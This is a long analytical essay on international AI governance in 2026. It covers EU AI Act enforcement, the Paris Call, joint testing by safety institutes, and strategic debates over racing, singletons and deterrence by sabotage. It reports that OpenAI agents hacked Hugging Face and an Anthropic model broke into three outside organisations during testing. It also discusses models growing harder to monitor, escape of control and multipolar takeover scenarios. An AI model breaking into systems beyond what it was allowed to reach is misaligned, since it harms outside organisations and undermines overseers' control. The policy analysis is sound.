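| Label AI-generated images | 5 | 10 | 1 | 85 | 94 |
| Wait three months before release | 25 | 75 | 1 | 0 | 74 |

The numbers are invented, except for the waiting costs in the last row, which are a quarter of a year's income. Testing spreads abroad because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so the results of tests done for Europe apply everywhere else too. To avoid this, the developer would have to build a second model. A website can show labels only where they are required, because it can detect roughly where its users are.

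The last row matters most for a race. If Europe required a long safety review before release, a developer could sell its model in America at once and in Europe three months later. It would lose some European income but none of its lead, so the rule would mostly delay Europeans' access to AI. Companies already stagger releases this way. OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to Americans in December 2024 and to users in the EU at the end of February 2025.

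Companies can also avoid the rules in other ways. Meta's licence for Llama 4 did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models. A developer can also keep its best model for internal use instead of putting it on the market, which will become more tempting as AI systems do more of the laboratories' research.

The evidence of a Brussels effect in AI is mixed. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI matched its safety work to the code just before enforcement began. But OpenAI had published its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, so it probably had to change little. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thought in 2025 that the code might indicate what the rest of the world would expect of frontier developers. Chatham House finds that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI", because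 many governments that might have copied the EU chose lighter rules or closer ties with the United States or China.

Influence also seems to have run from the United States to Europe. American laboratories invented safety frameworks, and European experts then made them part of a legal compliance system. This does less than a new safeguard would, but it makes the existing ones harder to drop. A company that fails to meet its duties under the Act risks a fine as well as the bad publicity it would risk by abandoning a voluntary promise.

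### The position of Chinese developers

Europe's leverage over Chinese developers depends on how they distribute their models. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a growing European market for Chinese models. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it switched to DeepSeek-V3. The brief American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 also made European companies more worried about relying on the United States.

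According to Huxiu, Chinese companies that sign European codes to win customers may run into Chinese limits on sending frontier models abroad, while those that stay out face higher compliance costs and have no say in how the rules develop. Chinese companies also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations signed, including Meta.

Open weights do not exempt a model with systemic risk from the AI Act. Huxiu suggests that frontier models with at least 70 billion parameters face the full duties, but the number of parameters alone does not determine this. The number of calculations needed for training is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold at which the Act presumes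 systemic risk. Many large open-weight models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the estimate.

Enforcing the law is harder still. A fine of 3% of revenue means little to a developer that gives its model away and has no office or bank account in Europe. The AI Office could order the model off the European market, but users would keep their copies. The Office has more leverage over companies like Siemens. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer's licence clearly excludes the EU, a company that still builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. That company would probably struggle to fulfil them, since it did not train the model and may not know what data was used. European customers may therefore put more pressure on Chinese developers than the AI Office can.

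### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For a company with $50 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

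The postponements that have attracted the most attention do not affect these powers. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing those rules, and many are late. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its point of contact.

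The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The first hard cases were that summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

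Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

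By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Publicly, it confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both accidents happened during testing. The counterargument is that developers must assess risks throughout a model's life, so an escape during a test may show that the assessment was inadequate. If the companies win, Europe will be able to regulate a model only once it goes on sale. It would have no power over the most advanced models during the months when they are least familiar, even if they break into European computers.

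Staffing is another constraint. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (2026) reports that the Commission's new enforcement team has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An open letter summarised by Uuk says that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check companies' computing use and test results.

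### Joint testing by the safety institutes

Governments can also influence developers through expertise. Britain has a much smaller market than the EU, but its AI Security Institute can find flaws that developers have missed. This gives developers a reason to let the institute test models before release.

Ten founding members launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its early joint exercises were meant to improve testing methods rather than to pass or fail a model.

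The first exercise, in 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, working in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. Small differences in how the institutes ran the same tests changed the results. Singapore led a second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi and Kiswahili. Language models graded many of the answers, but they were not reliable enough to replace human graders. In July 2025, a third exercise tested agents for fraud, leaks of private data and hacking.

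Disagreements over method are larger for agents, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, it completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an institute that ran the test once would have a 90% chance of seeing it fail, while one that ran it 20 times would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing it succeed at least once. Unless institutes agree on the number of attempts, they might disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

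China was not among the founding members. In February 2025 it set up its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to represent its experts abroad. The tests of Kimi K3 show that the institutes can examine Chinese models without China's participation, at least when the weights are about to become public. They cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer cooperates. Chinese experts also do not help decide questions such as how many attempts a test should allow, so Chinese officials would have less reason to accept the results.

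The network can make a finding from the institute in Tokyo comparable with one from London, and any later agreement on dangerous capabilities would need that comparability. It does not give any institute the power to stop a release.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gives the network a larger role. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, and about 50 people took part. The declaration contains three sets of promises:

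1. Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
2. Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, support outside evaluation and maintain ways to shut models down. Governments recognise that laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.
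3. All of them will share information about serious incidents and build systems for early warning. Governments will offer whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns.

Some of the promises have large exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

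The promise about shutdown is more precise. It covers models "during training and internal use", which is when the summer's accidents happened and where the AI Act may not apply. If companies keep it, the promise would fill a gap in the law, but nobody can fine them for breaking it.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and is open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian text does not.

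The United States and China did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either. Their absence from the signatories is easier to interpret alongside the other promises companies have made.

| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, safety chapter | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
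| Google, xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No | No |

Google had already accepted stricter duties in the EU code than anything in the Paris Call, so the strictness of the Paris Call can hardly explain why Google didn't sign it. Meta has refused to sign the EU code or the Paris Call but signed the American Accord. These missing signatures matter less to European regulators than they seem to, because the AI Act applies to Google and Meta regardless. The gap is more serious for Chinese developers, since none of them has signed any of the three documents.

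The Seoul commitments also show that a deadline can prompt companies to publish. Signatories had promised to release their safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the summit, and xAI published a draft. The Paris Call has no comparable deadline.

### APEC, the United Nations and proposals for a new body

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has a more useful membership for AI than most international bodies. Its 21 members include the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and therefore almost every holder of an important AI chokepoint except the Netherlands. In 2025 its leaders, including China's, endorsed an AI initiative that runs to 2030. But the initiative deals mainly with skills, infrastructure and economic growth. APEC also works by consensus, and its decisions are not binding.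 At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump's warning against regulation made agreement on anything stricter unlikely.

The United Nations includes everyone but has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can impose rules. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to lead the effort for almost all of that year.

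Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway led an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports it despite American resistance to international regulation. On 21 September, leaders from over 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of AI, but France did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. This appears to be the same initiative. If so, even governments that want common rules have not all backed the same text.

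Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney chaired before he became Canada's prime minister. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies. Its members agree on standards, adopt them at home and review one another's progress, though the board has no power to give them orders. A similar board for AI would not need a treaty, but American and Chinese regulators would have to attend, and the United States has no federal AI regulator.

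### Whether effective rules have to wait for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that any of this will produce durable governance before a crisis makes inaction more harmful than cooperation. It argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it could use domestic law, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. International bodies that decide by consensus tend to settle on whatever their least willing member will accept. Governments also have far less money for regulating AI than the companies have to invest. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion.

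Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more hopeful. He and colleagues at the University of Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents issued over a decade by international bodies, including the UN, NATO, APEC and the African Union. They found that the bodies increasingly shared priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and cooperation on security, but chose different ways to pursue them. They had expected rivalry between the United States and China to have split the bodies into camps.

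Turbov's main example is transparency. APEC members stress that human officials should have the final say over decisions made with AI. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations requires that people know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on shared principles. Turbov calls these approaches *functionally equivalent* because each lets people examine and challenge a decision. Governments could therefore recognise one another's rules without making them identical. He also argues that such agreement lasts longer than a negotiated treaty because it does not depend on good relations between leaders.

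The convergence is probably real, but it is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests. The same governments belong to several of these bodies; the United States, for example, is a member of the UN, NATO, APEC and the G20. Turbov himself notes that the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, became a baseline for the G20, which looks more like copying than independent agreement. Shared goals are also easy to endorse, since a government can support accountability without making any company delay a release.

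Functional equivalence is harder to achieve for frontier models. Two countries can protect patients' data in different ways, and each country's rules will mostly protect its own patients. But if a country only requires disclosure for a model that can build cyberattacks, it exposes its neighbours to the same attacks as itself. Overlapping rules are less effective the more closely a danger resembles the orchard in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, where restraint worked only if everyone joined in.

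The events of 2026 partly test both views. The summer's accidents prompted more government action than years of conferences had. Within about four months, the EU had questioned two leading laboratories, the White House had its Accord, the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, and nine governments had signed the Paris Call. This fits Chatham House's argument, although none of these steps limits what a developer may build. But the AI Office could demand answers only because the EU had passed its law two years earlier, when there was no crisis.

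The Chernobyl disaster suggests how the two views fit together. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a convention that requires governments to report such accidents immediately. They agreed so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary reporting guidelines in 1985. Governments had largely ignored these guidelines until they needed a text to work from. The equivalent preparation for AI would be to agree on a definition of a serious incident and a standard reporting form. The signatories of the Paris Call could finish both without the United States or China.

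## One leading project or a balance of several

Most proposed rules for AI assume that several powers will go on sharing the lead. Some strategists hope instead that one of them will get far enough ahead to develop AI carefully and set terms for the rest. Others think nobody should have that much power, and want several states or companies to keep one another in check.

### The case for one leader

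Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He uses *singleton* to mean a world with a single decision-making body at the top. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, an AI system, or a set of effectively enforced global rules. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superintelligence could create a singleton by gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it take control of the world.

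Whether one project leads or several stay balanced depends partly on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI needs to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A leader seven months ahead will finish before its nearest rival has begun if that takes three months, but the two will be almost level for most of the period if it takes ten years. A singleton, a single decision-maker with no competitors, appeals to people worried about safety because it can take its time over a dangerous step. Bostrom saw collaboration between projects as a way to reduce the pressure to race, and he did not urge any country to make itself a singleton.

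Later writers turned the idea into advice for the United States. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose version Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it, for example by doing extra work on alignment (making AI systems act as intended) just as AI began to improve itself rapidly. In his view, Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

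In May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. According to The Decoder, in the company's preferred scenario the United States closes gaps in its chip controls, cracks down on distillation and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei had earlier told ChinaTalk that people who warn China will jump ahead if America slows itself down are "absolutely correct".

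A leader that spends a month on extra safety work loses a month of its lead if its rival keeps going. Six months of this work would use up nearly all of the average American lead of seven months, but only a quarter of a 24-month lead. Using a lead for safety work therefore requires a much longer one than the United States has usually had. Export controls might lengthen the American lead by slowing China, which seems less dangerous than speeding up American development.

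A long lead may also be hard to keep. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord looks at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concludes that key ideas would leak even from an AI laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end.

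### Why a large lead could be dangerous

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States too. Past rulers needed officials and soldiers who could refuse to obey, and AI might replace many of them.

Having a single leading project also means that if its system escapes control, no comparable system elsewhere can help contain it. A lead gives a project the opportunity to be careful, but doesn't ensure that it will be. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use that opportunity, since its stated aim is global AI dominance. The White House Accord also sets no limit on speed.

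The most serious objection is that rivals may attack before the lead becomes decisive. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But states have gone to war to stop a rival from becoming too strong, and in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war over a smaller change in the balance of power. The risk of attack would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly.

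Other countries may reject even a generous leader's terms. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. The loser of the AI race would probably view a safety regime designed by the winner in much the same way.

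### Whether racing is in a state's own interest

A country that wants a commanding lead usually has to race for it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. It presents the view it opposes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0.

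These payoffs leave out the dangers that racing creates, such as loss of control, misuse and preventive war. Suppose each country that races adds a danger that lowers both countries' expected payoffs by c. If its rival waits, a country gets 3 by waiting and 4 − c by racing. If its rival races, it gets −c by waiting and 2 − 2c by racing.

| Danger added by each racer (c) | Rival waits: wait or race | Rival races: wait or race | Best choice |
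|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or 4 | 0 or 2 | Race |
| 1.5 | 3 or 2.5 | −1.5 or −1 | Do what the rival does |
| 2.5 | 3 or 1.5 | −2.5 or −3 | Wait |

In the middle row, each country needs to believe that the other will wait. In the bottom row, each should wait even if the other races, but only because a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely. If the first racer alone created all the danger, which is close to what Tan assumes, the second would lose nothing by racing too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a country adds to the danger when its rival is already being reckless. A second racer plausibly does add to the risk of losing control of AI, because each project could fail separately.

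Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race. But they think that no rival is certain to race, and that a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

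Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing to superintelligence. Its government does not publicly talk or act as if it were, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. However, Roussel and colleagues mention a critic of a moratorium who pointed to Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. That plan is a company's rather than a state's, but American racing also began with companies. The controls that both governments announced in October and November 2026 look more like racing than the earlier loosening did.

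### The case for several powers and Critch's reply

Supporters of a multipolar future point out that several independent AI systems give humanity more than one chance of getting alignment right. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being aligned. A single system then has a 20% chance of being misaligned, with nothing able to oppose it. With four independent systems, the chance that all are misaligned is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 20% to 59%.

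Four systems are safer than one only if the aligned ones can contain the misaligned ones. They might manage this if all four were about equally capable, because people could side with the aligned systems and give them the advantage. It would be harder to stop a system that could release an engineered virus. The systems must also fail independently, but models trained on similar data, or on one another's outputs through distillation, may share the same faults.

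Supporters also argue that systems of unrelated design can check each other's work with less risk of colluding, and that personal AI agents could find partners, negotiate and monitor agreements so easily that people would need fewer central authorities. These benefits require power to be spread widely among companies, groups and individuals, so a balance between two governments that each controlled all the AI in their own country would provide few of them.

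The researcher Andrew Critch had already described how such a world could go wrong in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies hand more and more management to AI to avoid losing business to competitors that do. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, and they grow too fast and become too complex for anyone to regulate. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. This happens even though each AI system serves its company well and none rebels, and if one company stops, another takes its place.

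Solving alignment would not rule out a gradual loss of control. An aligned system would presumably warn its owners, but an owner who listened would lose customers to those who didn't. The warning would help only if the owners could make a binding agreement with one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include a similar loss of control in their list of risks, and note that it rests on different assumptions from a takeover by misaligned AI.

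Critch's argument supports enforceable rules, but not necessarily a single winner. He has also studied programs that can read each other's code, which may cooperate because each can verify how the other will behave. A treaty that reliably enforced itself would be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, but it could still leave several developers in business.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to keep a balance before any such treaty exists. The authors expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner control over everyone else, and they think this threat should discourage states from seeking such control. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

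Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore argue that MAIM needs neither a second-strike capability nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

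MAIM can work only if a state detects a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that chips and data centres may be poor guides to progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials because better algorithms had reduced the computing power it needed. A government might miss an advance like this, or suspect a bid for dominance when another state is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. Spies who monitor a project can also steal from it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has these problems. They recommend inspecting data centres and verifying where chips are.

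Rivals also need some shared idea of what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the trigger, meaning that AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this comes dangerously late and that developers can approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years, and they think a vague threshold can still deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would lead to a nuclear response. In 2026, AI did a growing share of the laboratories' research, apparently without any rival threatening sabotage, which supports MIRI's point about small steps.

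The sabotage also has to work, and developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth G, a sabotaged one costs L, and sabotage succeeds with probability q. A state is better off not trying if

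q·L ≥ (1 − q)·G, or equivalently q ≥ G/(G + L)

If G is 100 and the state risks only a project worth 10, so L is 10, sabotage must succeed at least 91% of the time to deter it. If the state also risks wider attacks that raise L to 100, a 50% success rate is enough. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift from disabling projects towards punishing countries, which is more likely to start a war. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues go further, arguing that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. On that view, L is close to zero and only near-certain sabotage would deter.

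Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined state, because the state must spend money on protection and may choose less provocative methods. They could add that a delay is often enough to prevent dominance. If the leader is seven months ahead, sabotage that delays it by eight months puts its rival in front. Such sabotage does much less to prevent superintelligence, since the rival can carry on.

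To keep sabotage from turning into war, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres far from cities and agreeing on a ladder of responses, from covert interference up to physical attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side's laboratories would also need security strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the work there. Such weak security would also make it hard to stop those states from stealing the models.

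Wildeford and Oscar Delaney were sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, partly because they doubted that either country could get far enough ahead to frighten the other when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. Delaney later estimated the odds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are personal estimates, but they show how a strategy that needs several things to go right can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

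### What changes with three or more powers

Most of this work considers only two countries. Roussel and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated, and MIRI explicitly leaves out third parties. Additional powers would make deterrence less reliable in two opposite ways.

False alarms become more likely as the number of powers grows, because each government has to watch all the others. Two powers have two such watches to keep between them, three have six and five have 20. Suppose each government has a 2% chance a year, for each rival it watches, of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and sabotaging it. The chance of at least one needless attack is then about 4% a year with two powers, 11% with three and 33% with five.

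A real bid may also go unanswered. Suppose that stopping it is worth 4 to each rival, but any rival that acts loses 1 to retaliation. A lone rival would act, but two rivals who cannot coordinate may each wait for the other. In the symmetric equilibrium, each holds back a quarter of the time, so neither acts about 6% of the time. With three rivals, each holds back half the time, and nobody acts 12.5% of the time. Advance agreement on who may act would reduce both problems, since one power would be responsible and the others could check its evidence. But the power under suspicion would be unlikely to accept a rival's right to attack it.

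Companies complicate this further. China would have to watch several American laboratories, and disabling one would mostly help the others. If China had a 90% chance of disabling each of four laboratories, it would have only a 66% chance of disabling all four. Companies also rent computing power abroad, so an attack on a Chinese company's training run might hit a data centre in Malaysia, whose government had no part in the dispute.

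Some powers have little AI of their own to lose. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because Russia cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. The United States could not restrain Russia by threatening Russian data centres, so it would have to use some other threat, such as sanctions or military force. The two countries would then no longer be deterring each other by threatening each other's AI projects.

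A state can also be vulnerable in a domain where someone else leads. The United States depends on Taiwan for chips and on China for minerals, so China could threaten American AI without attacking an American laboratory. Withholding minerals would be reversible and less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre. An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would be severe and irreversible, and most of the immediate victims would be Taiwanese. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race makes a war over the island more likely.

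Supply cuts also work slowly, so a chokepoint can deter a long build-up but not a final training run by a country that has already installed enough chips to finish it. Cutting supply cannot undo the release of an open-weight model either.

These limits are a reason to set the threshold earlier. MIRI suggests setting it at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Inspectors could detect a violation more easily, and suppliers would have time to respond without violence. This would require the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which depend on much larger powers and would bear part of the cost of any cut-off.
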